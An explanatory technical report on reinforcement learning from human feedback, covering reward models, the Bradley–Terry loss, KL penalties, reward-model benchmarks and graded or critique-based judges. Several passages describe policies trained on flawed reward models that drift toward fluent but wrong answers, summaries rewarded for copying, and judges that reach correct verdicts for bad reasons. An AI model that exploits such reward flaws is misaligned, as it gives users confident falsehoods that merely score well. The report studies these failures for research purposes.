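# Rewards learned from human preferences, and the case for reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning alone

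## Background on imitation, comparison and reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People see two or more answers to the same question and choose the one they think is best. A separate network learns from many of these choices to score any answer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. In 2022, OpenAI named RLHF as the method behind ChatGPT, and developers of leading assistants have used it widely since.

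Training a model on examples of good answers is simpler than training it with comparisons and scores, and developers normally do it first. They add the second step because imitation alone falls short in some ways. The scores can't be fully trusted, though, since a bad answer can get a high score.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Sampling one of them, appending it and repeating the step produces text. The probability of a whole text s of k tokens is therefore a product:

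p(s) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₖ | s₁ … sₖ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to maximise the average logarithm of this product over a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Statisticians call this maximum-likelihood estimation, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the later stages of training in the same statistical terms.

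Pretraining produces a good model of documents, with no particular tendency to answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and remarks about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been trained further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

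Both models produced the right name, so in this case further training mainly changed how the model responds to a question and added little to its knowledge of presidents. Lambert calls this the elicitation view of later training, and thinks it fits training recipes that use little compute better than the compute-heavy ones now common for frontier models.

This report uses one example from here on. Someone asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened, and there are three possible answers. The short answer is "1869", which is correct. The long answer is a fluent paragraph about Ferdinand de Lesseps and the route to India, and it confidently gives the opening year as 1859, when digging began. The third answer is "I don't know".

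A language model assigns a probability to each of these answers. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions is called a policy, so the model is a policy whose actions are answers. The notation π(y | x) means the probability that the policy π assigns to an answer y, given a prompt x. Every method below changes these probabilities.

### The three stages

The pipeline that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of its GPT-3 model, became the standard description of RLHF. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A demonstration is an answer that someone has written or picked out as an example to imitate, and SFT raises the probability of demonstrations token by token. It maximises

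Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token yₜ of every demonstration. This is the pretraining objective applied to different text, with one practical change: developers usually leave the tokens of the prompt out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, and this stage used some 13,000 prompts. If a contractor writes "1869" for the Suez question, training makes "1869" more probable after it. The objective contains no term for the other two answers. They lose probability only because the total must stay at one, and nothing marks a wrong date as worse than an admission of ignorance.

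The next step is to train the reward model on preference data, which records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a judge chose. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people for absolute numbers, but found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. They therefore switched to comparisons, asking people to choose the best of four texts.

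A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single score. They then train it to score chosen answers above rejected ones. The reward model can be much smaller than the model it is used to train. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters for policies of up to 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

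The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, receives a reward, and is updated to make well-rewarded actions more probable. In a video game, each action changes the situation for the next, but RLHF usually treats the whole answer as one action, with a single reward at the end, and the next prompt is unrelated to the last. People don't write or rank answers at this stage, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used here had no human labels. Suppose the policy samples the long answer to the Suez question. The reward model scores it, and if the score is higher than expected for that prompt, the update makes the long answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far any one update can change the policy.

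Developers can then collect labelers' comparisons of the improved policy's answers, fit a new reward model and train again. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons still used answers from the supervised models, and some used answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

### The objective of the last stage

Reinforcement learning in RLHF does not chase the score alone. It maximises

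J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first part is the expected reward, which is the reward model's average score for the policy's answers to sampled prompts. The second part is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model, π₀. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers drawn from the current policy. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy shifts toward answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

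In an invented example, the starting model gives the short answer with probability 0.5, the long answer with 0.3 and "I don't know" with 0.2, and a flawed reward model scores them 1, 2 and 0. The expected reward is 1.1. Changing the probabilities to 0.1, 0.9 and 0 would raise it to 1.9, at a divergence of about 0.83. With β at 0.1, the objective rises from 1.1 to about 1.82, so training favours the new policy, which gives the long answer, with its wrong date, nine times in ten. With β at 1, the objective would fall to about 1.07, so training would favour the starting model over the new policy.

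The penalty measures only how unusual an answer was for the starting model, not whether it is true. Always giving the long answer, which had probability 0.3, produces a divergence of about 1.2, while always giving a string that the starting model produced once in a million tries produces one of about 13.8. The penalty therefore protects much better against gibberish that happens to score well than against a fluent error that the model was already likely to make.

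Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for penalizing the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied. It also keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, where labelers judged only the style of a passage, the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. They also found that runs with the same penalty coefficient, β, could end at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

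The starting model varies between papers. Ziegler and colleagues used the language model before any reinforcement learning, while Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, used the model after SFT on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewarded the policy for still predicting pretraining text well, because RLHF had lowered its performance on some public language benchmarks.

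### From Atari games to present practice

Researchers learned rewards from people before they applied the method to language. Christiano and colleagues set the modern pattern in 2017 with Atari games and simulated robots. People compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, a network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a large pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. On style, people preferred the continuations of a model trained with 5,000 comparisons to those of the original model 86% of the time. Over the next three years, researchers applied RLHF to summaries, question answering with a web browser, and dialogue. In the 2022 InstructGPT work, labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.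 ChatGPT used the same methods with slightly different data collection.

Since about 2024, a second source of reward has come into use alongside the learned one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example against a known solution or by running test cases. A program could mark the Suez question by looking for "1869", but it could not judge whether a letter of condolence is tactful. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer option for such open-ended tasks, in which a language model checks the answer against each item in a rubric, or list of explicit criteria, and combines the results into a score.

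Current recipes mix these sources in different proportions. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a model from NVIDIA, describes RLVR as the main stage, followed by RLHF to improve instruction-following and general interaction quality. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on its successor, reports broad RLVR followed by more than ten specialist models that pass their skills to the final one. The chat specialist was trained using RLHF with a learned judge. The factuality specialist was also rewarded for abstaining when uncertain, so it would get credit for answering "I don't know" in the Suez example.

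Some developers have dropped the classic reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only automatic checks, since every prompt had one, and explains that the noise of a learned reward model could swamp the training signal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using simple checks where they suffice and, for everything else, a language model that judges answers against rubrics. That judge still depends on a small, varied set of human annotations, so the method reduces the role of human judgment without removing it.

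### Wanting, choosing and scoring

In RLHF, "human preferences" can mean what a person wants, what a person chooses when comparing answers, or the number that a reward model assigns.

The person asking about the Suez Canal wants the year, and would presumably rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong one. A paid judge who compares the short answer with the long one without looking up the date may well choose the long one because it seems thorough. The reward model learns only from this choice and thousands of others, and then scores answers that no judge has seen. The judge can choose an answer the person wouldn't want, and the reward model can fail to predict what the judge would choose. More labels from the same hurried judge would fix only the second kind of error.

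Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labelers could misread what users meant, because the labelers had not written most of the prompts. They described their result as alignment with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. Those labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The team also tested how well reward models predicted labelers' choices. In cross-validation, accuracy was 72.4% for labelers whose data the models had been trained on and 69.6% for labelers left out of training. The small drop is good evidence that the scores carry over to other people from the same labor pool, but it doesn't show whether the labelers' choices were good.

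Ziegler and colleagues ran into that last problem when they trained models to write summaries. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the team suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The training had fitted the labelers' choices well, but asking the same labelers again could not show whether readers wanted copied sentences.

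Real preference data seldom shows which of several possible reasons led to a choice. Liu and colleagues reproduce an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many models, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that political positions change and suggests checking a recent source. The preferred answer is correct, but it is also longer, more polite and more cautious, and the record doesn't show which of these qualities led the judge to choose it.

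## How comparisons become a score

A judge's choice records only which of two answers won, while reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer. Most reward models get from one to the other with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

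P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that A wins, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. The model allows for noisy choices, since the answer with the lower score can still win sometimes.

### From choices to a training loss

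Nobody observes the scores, so developers look for the ones that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is maximum-likelihood estimation again, applied to choices where pretraining applied it to text. Suppose that in comparison i a judge saw the prompt xᵢ, chose the answer yᵢ⁺ and rejected yᵢ⁻. If the choices are independent of one another once the scores are given, the probability of the whole record is a product:

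∏ σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign and dividing by the number of comparisons, n, gives an average loss for training to minimise:

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

Treating the comparisons as independent is only an approximation. For instance, the 36 pairs from one labeler's ranking of nine answers all depend on that person's reading of the prompt.

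This loss is the one used in logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Liu and colleagues show the connection by writing the score as r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of numbers with which the language model represents a prompt and answer (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA) and η is a list of weights. The difference between the two answers' scores is then η · [φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)], so the regression predicts whether the judge chose A from the difference between the answers' features. Anything the two answers have in common cancels out. In practice, training usually adjusts the language model as well as η, so the features change too, but the loss stays the same.

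Suppose a reward model gives the short Suez answer a score of 1.2 and the long one 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a judge will choose the short answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the judge chooses the short answer, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the judge chooses the long one. The loss also pushes the gap wider after a short choice and narrower after a long one. The strength of the push is the probability the model gave to the choice the judge didn't make, which is 0.27 when the judge chooses the short answer and 0.73 when the judge chooses the long one. If many judges compare this pair and 73% choose the short answer, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.

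The same reasoning gives the best-fitting gap for any other split among the judges:

| Share of judges choosing A | Best-fitting gap, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 100% | no finite value |

In the last row, widening the gap always reduces the loss. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it never reaches zero. Pairs in real data are normally like this, because often only one judge has labeled each pair, which makes the agreement 100%. Two things keep the gaps finite. The reward model uses the same parameters for every pair, so it can't easily widen one gap without also widening gaps between similar answers where a judge chose the other way. Developers also stop training early, traditionally after one pass through the data. One pass may be too few. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025)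 trained reward models under many settings, and eight of their best eighteen had gone through the data twice.

### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to both Suez scores gives 6.2 and 5.2. The gap is still 1, so the prediction and the loss don't change. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves more generally that adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't show whether 6.2 is a good score, or whether a Suez answer that scores 6.2 is better than a letter of condolence that scores 3.

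This freedom does no harm in reinforcement learning, because adding c(x) changes the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. It can cause trouble when someone applies one cut-off score to answers from many prompts, for example to filter training data.

The size of a gap is easier to misread. It reflects how consistently judges choose one answer, which may have little to do with how much better that answer is. Suppose two paragraphs differ only in a spelling mistake. If 95% of judges choose the clean one, the fitted gap is about 2.9. If two other paragraphs differ only in the year the canal opened, and few judges look it up, perhaps 60% choose the correct one, for a gap of 0.4. A reward model that learned these choices perfectly would penalise the spelling mistake about seven times as heavily as the wrong date. Reinforcement learning then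 averages such scores as if they measured value. A gap near zero is also ambiguous, because the judges could all be indifferent or be evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

A single choice also doesn't show the reasons behind it, as in the PRISM example, so a reward model has to infer them from many comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model fills in missing comparisons by adding the gaps between scores. If the short Suez answer leads the long one by 1, and the long one leads "I don't know" by 2, then the short answer leads "I don't know" by 3. The model then predicts that 95% of judges would choose the short answer over "I don't know", even if nobody has compared the two. This lets a few comparisons order many answers, but it assumes that people's choices follow the same pattern, and they may not.

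### When no set of scores fits the choices

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what training produces in that case, starting from the records of choices without assuming that hidden scores exist. Each pair of answers A and B in the data has some true probability that A wins. They prove that scores can reproduce all these probabilities exactly if and only if each answer has a positive number h such that the odds of A beating B are always h(A)/h(B). The score is then the logarithm of h.

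One way of collecting data guarantees this. Draw the chosen answer from one source and the rejected answer from another, independently of each other, as when a strong model writes all the good examples and a weak model all the bad ones. The score then has a simple meaning:

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

Here p₊ is the probability of drawing y as the chosen answer and p₋ the probability of drawing it as the rejected one. An answer scores highly if it is chosen much more often than it is rejected. Pukdee and colleagues warn about data in which someone edits a rejected answer to make the chosen one, because the two are then far from independent. Dependence is only a warning sign, because ordinary comparisons, where a judge picks between two samples, can fit the Bradley–Terry model even when the chosen and rejected answers aren't independent in this sense.

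Even if no scores fit, training looks for the scores whose predictions come closest to the judges' choices on the pairs that the developers happened to collect. This follows from a proof by Pukdee and colleagues that the training loss equals a constant plus an average KL divergence between the judges' true choice probabilities and the model's predictions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

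An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose 70% of judges choose the short Suez answer over the long one, 70% choose the long one over "I don't know", and 70% choose "I don't know" over the short one. These preferences form a cycle, so no scores can match all three. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives the answers equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If the developers never collect the third comparison, the best fit puts the short answer 0.85 above the long one and the long one 0.85 above "I don't know". It then predicts that 84% of judges would choose the short answer over "I don't know", but only 30% would.

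More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 items. They used one set of choice probabilities that fitted the Bradley–Terry model and another that they had altered so that it didn't fit but had the same closest-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, training came close to those scores in both cases, but the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

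They also found that the choice of pairs matters in real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on answers from one of the four, UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instruction-following comparisons. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy. Two datasets that concentrate on safety gave 74% and 75%, and the remaining dataset, SHP, gave 78%. The safety datasets produced larger score gaps than SHP did, but their comparisons gave less information about the differences that mattered in the test. One caution is that the test labels came from another reward model, not from people.

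### An early reward model for summaries

The method's first thorough trial on language was an OpenAI project to summarise Reddit posts. As described earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had ended up with labelers who rewarded copied sentences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, responded by managing the labeling much more closely. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, commented regularly on their work and kept checking how often they agreed with the researchers. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). By this measure, the labelers had learned to match the researchers' judgments about as well as the researchers matched one another's.

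The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. For each post, the team took summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the starting policy and the Reddit user who wrote the post, and asked a labeler which of two was better. The reward model began as a language model fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. The team added a layer with random initial weights that output a single number, and trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss. Comparisons don't fix a zero point for the scores, so the team then shifted them to make the Reddit users' own summaries average zero.

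Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons to see what made them more accurate. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. At that rate, an eightfold increase in data, from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, adds a little over three percentage points.

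The reward model carried over fairly well to news articles, which it had not trained on. The 6.7-billion-parameter version matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). A model could still score higher than that. Two labelers can disagree because either of them made an unusual choice, whereas a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be wrong only when the one labeler it was tested against chose differently from the majority. If every comparison were equally contested, 66.9% agreement between labelers would mean that such a model could match a labeler's choice about 79% of the time.

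Other tests showed that the scores depended on meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. Its accuracy was only 62% on pairs of summaries from policies trained with human feedback. Those pairs were presumably closer in quality and so harder to tell apart, but a reward model has to judge that kind of answer during reinforcement learning.

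### Accuracy on current benchmarks

Each of these accuracy figures comes from one team's own labelers, so they can't be used to rank reward models from different developers. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first public benchmark for that purpose. Its prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety, and each comes with one chosen and one rejected answer. A reward model gets a point when it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. Scores soon rose, but some of the rise was unreliable. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model, later removed 4,957 pairs from its training data because they overlapped with the benchmark's prompts.

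Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder and cleaner than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The best model in the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety and 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers, but only 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u".

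One part of the benchmark tests the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for right ones. Otherwise, reinforcement learning could push a policy toward always answering "red" as strongly as it pushes the policy toward answering correctly.

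A high score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 reward models on five benchmarks. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 78.2% on RewardBench 2 and between 70% and 83% on the others. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7% on RewardBench 2 but only 52% and 53% on two tests made of simple pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Specialised benchmarks have followed, such as *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) for long research reports.

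"Accuracy" also means different things in these results. Stiennon and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicted people's choices. Most of RewardBench 2 measures whether a reward model scores the correct answer above the others, with correctness established by programs, manual checks or other language models. A reward model that perfectly predicted the hurried judge in the Suez example would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

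### Whether an accurate reward model trains a good policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of how well it picks answers this way. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

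The results for reinforcement learning were different. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These were built from a different Llama model than the policy was, or were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than simply download it.

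Other evidence supports this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation, among top models, between scores on the original RewardBench and results after RLHF. In a small comparison by Wang and colleagues, the reward model ArmoRM scored 66.5% on RewardBench 2 and FsfairX scored 62.9%, but the policy trained with FsfairX did better on both of their tests. FsfairX had the higher average accuracy across all five benchmarks, so a broader measure of accuracy would have correctly predicted which policy did better.

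Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the algorithms used in RLHF also depend on their spread, because they make an answer more likely when its score is above the policy's average and less likely when it is below. If all the answers that the policy tends to produce score almost the same, training changes it little. Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance, the average squared difference between the score of a sampled answer and the policy's mean score for that prompt.

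Suppose a reward model gives gibberish −1, the short Suez answer 0.98, "I don't know" 0.97 and the long answer 0.96. The answers are ranked correctly, but a policy that never writes gibberish gets almost the same reward for every answer. With the starting probabilities used earlier (0.5 for the short answer, 0.3 for the long one and 0.2 for "I don't know"), the variance of the reward is about 0.00008. Another reward model gives the short answer 0.9, the long one −0.1 and "I don't know" −0.3. It wrongly scores the long answer, which contains a false date, above "I don't know", but the variance is about 0.3, so it will move the policy toward the correct answer much faster.

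Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, this minimum time rises tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model works because it gives one truly good answer a very high score, even though it gets nearly everything else wrong. This extreme case was built to show that accuracy alone does not guarantee speed. Variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may separate the answers that one policy tends to give but not those of another. This may partly explain why reward models built from a different starting model did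 so badly in the experiments of Malik and colleagues.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true reward, so that they could measure progress. They trained five reward models on its choices and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. The five ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. The sixth ranked all of them correctly but raised the true reward much more slowly. For the first couple of training passes, an imperfect reward model even worked better than the true reward. Across the reward models, the rise in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The researchers warn that the negative correlation doesn't hold in general, since it is partly due to the squeezed model, which they designed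 to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

A high-variance reward model must also be accurate to be useful. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

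## Other designs for the reward signal

A single choice between two answers doesn't show how strongly the judge preferred the winner, or why. Developers have tried collecting more detail from judges and having language models do some of the judging. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), doesn't use a separate reward model.

### Degrees of preference, ties and rankings

The simplest addition is to ask annotators how much better the chosen answer is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators say whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences.

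Developers have put such grades into the Bradley–Terry loss in several ways. Write g for the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, m for a number that grows with the grade, and p for a probability that does the same:

Margin: −log σ(g − m)

Scaling: −m · log σ(g)

Soft label: −p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log σ(−g)

Meta's Llama 2 team tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for grades from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". When the preferred response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the ordinary loss widens that gap with a gradient of size 0.27. A margin of 3 raises the gradient to 0.88, and multiplying the loss by 3 raises it to 0.81. A soft label instead sets a target for the gap, which is 2.9 if the label gives the preferred response a 0.95 probability of being better and 0.6 if the probability is 0.65. The target is finite even when only one judge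 has labeled the pair.

The gains from using grades are small. The 70-billion-parameter reward models that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained on the same pairs scored 91.5% on RewardBench without grades, 91.5% with margins and 92.7% with scaling. Grades are also noisy. Annotators' agreement on which response was better and by how much was 0.489, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team raised it to 0.878 by keeping the three closest labels for each pair and dropping pairs where those labels still conflicted or averaged out to about zero. This removed roughly 30% of the pairs and most of the evidence about where people disagree.

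Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that nobody derived these losses from a model of how people choose grades, so the values of m and p are guesses. They use the ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ordered categories, to learn such values from the data. Cut points divide the possible differences in reward between answers A and B into bands, one for each grade, with a band around zero for ties. The probability that a judge's grade falls above a cut point c is σ(r(A) − r(B) − c).

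In an invented example, the cut points are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the short Suez answer scores 1 more than the long one. A judge then has a 27% chance of calling the short answer much better, a 35% chance of calling it slightly better, a 20% chance of calling a tie and an 18% chance of favouring the long answer. A tie counts as evidence that the gap in scores is small, whereas the ordinary loss has no outcome for a tie.

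Afsharrad and colleagues tested the model against three alternatives (margins, scaling and soft labels) on three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The version with symmetrical cut points beat all three in seven of the twelve comparisons, a modest advantage. In its best case it made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and the score gap on the pairs it ranked wrongly averaged 0.5 instead of 3.8. The smaller gaps are harder to interpret than the lower error count, because the method penalises large cut points, which also shrinks the scale of the scores.

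Judges can also rank several answers at once. Developers can split a ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, or treat it as a single event using the Plackett–Luce model. This model assumes that a judge picks the best answer from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on:

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))] × exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))]

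If the short answer scores 3, the long one 2, and "I don't know" 0, the chance of that order is 0.71 × 0.88, or about 0.62. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Rankings can reveal groups of judges that pairwise choices can't. Suppose half the judges rank the answers in the order just given and half in reverse. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if all the judges were indifferent, but the full rankings contain only two of the six possible orders. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify such groups and that rankings of at least three answers are needed. Ranking takes judges longer, though. Developers also have to fit separate scores for each group, because a single set would average the groups together.

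*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that can represent such disagreement about a single answer. It gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, so an answer that half the judges rate highly and half rate poorly can have a peak at each end. Reinforcement learning still needs a single number, and averaging the ratings can produce one that no judge gave, such as a 5 from a 2 and an 8. Extra labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" tie the ratings to absolute quality, which comparisons can't do. These labels barely changed average accuracy on four benchmarks, from 70.4% to 70.3% for the smallest model and from 73.1% to 73.8% for the largest.

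### Scores for separate qualities

The HelpSteer2 annotators also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn to predict all five ratings by minimising the squared errors. A developer could then see that the long Suez answer reads well but is wrong, which a single score would hide.

To use these scores in reinforcement learning, developers must combine them, usually as a weighted sum. Suppose the short answer scores 4 for correctness and 1 for thoroughness, and the long answer scores 0 and 4. With equal weights, the short answer wins by 2.5 to 2. If thoroughness gets 70% of the weight, the long answer wins by 2.8 to 1.9. A developer could instead require a minimum score for correctness, so that thoroughness could never make up for a wrong date. Either way, the developer decides how much each quality counts relative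 to the other, whereas judges who only pick the better answer overall make that decision themselves.

Separate scores make a reward model easier to inspect, but they don't necessarily make it more accurate. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' reward model scored 92.4% on RewardBench with all five qualities and 93.0% with helpfulness alone. Ratings are also coarser than comparisons. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Combining the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone. The team trained a model first to predict helpfulness ratings and then on graded comparisons with the scaled loss, and it scored 93.7%.

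### Judges that write a critique

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a comparison of two answers and then gives a verdict. Writing the comparison first can help the model catch errors, such as a wrong date, before it gives the verdict, and it lets developers read the reasons. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that match human labels.

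With only two possible verdicts, a judge can be right for bad reasons. It could pick the short Suez answer for being concise, without noticing the wrong date in the long one, and still earn the full reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens by comparing judges' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. Among correct verdicts, the critique failed to match the human one 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge. These figures may overstate the problem, since a sound point that the human critic didn't make would count against the judge.

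The team then added a bonus for correct verdicts whose critiques matched the main points of the human critique. Few datasets include human critiques, so the team trained another model to predict the bonus for the rest. The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The team also trained two policies, the first using a judge trained with the bonus and the second using a judge trained without it. Four other language models compared the policies' answers. On average, they preferred the first policy 52% of the time and the second 39%, with the rest ties.

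The bonus made each step of the judge's training 26% slower for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% slower for a 32-billion-parameter one. Using any generative judge also takes a lot of computation, because it must write a text for every comparison. Its verdicts on pairs don't directly give each answer a score, so Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a tournament among the answers to get one.

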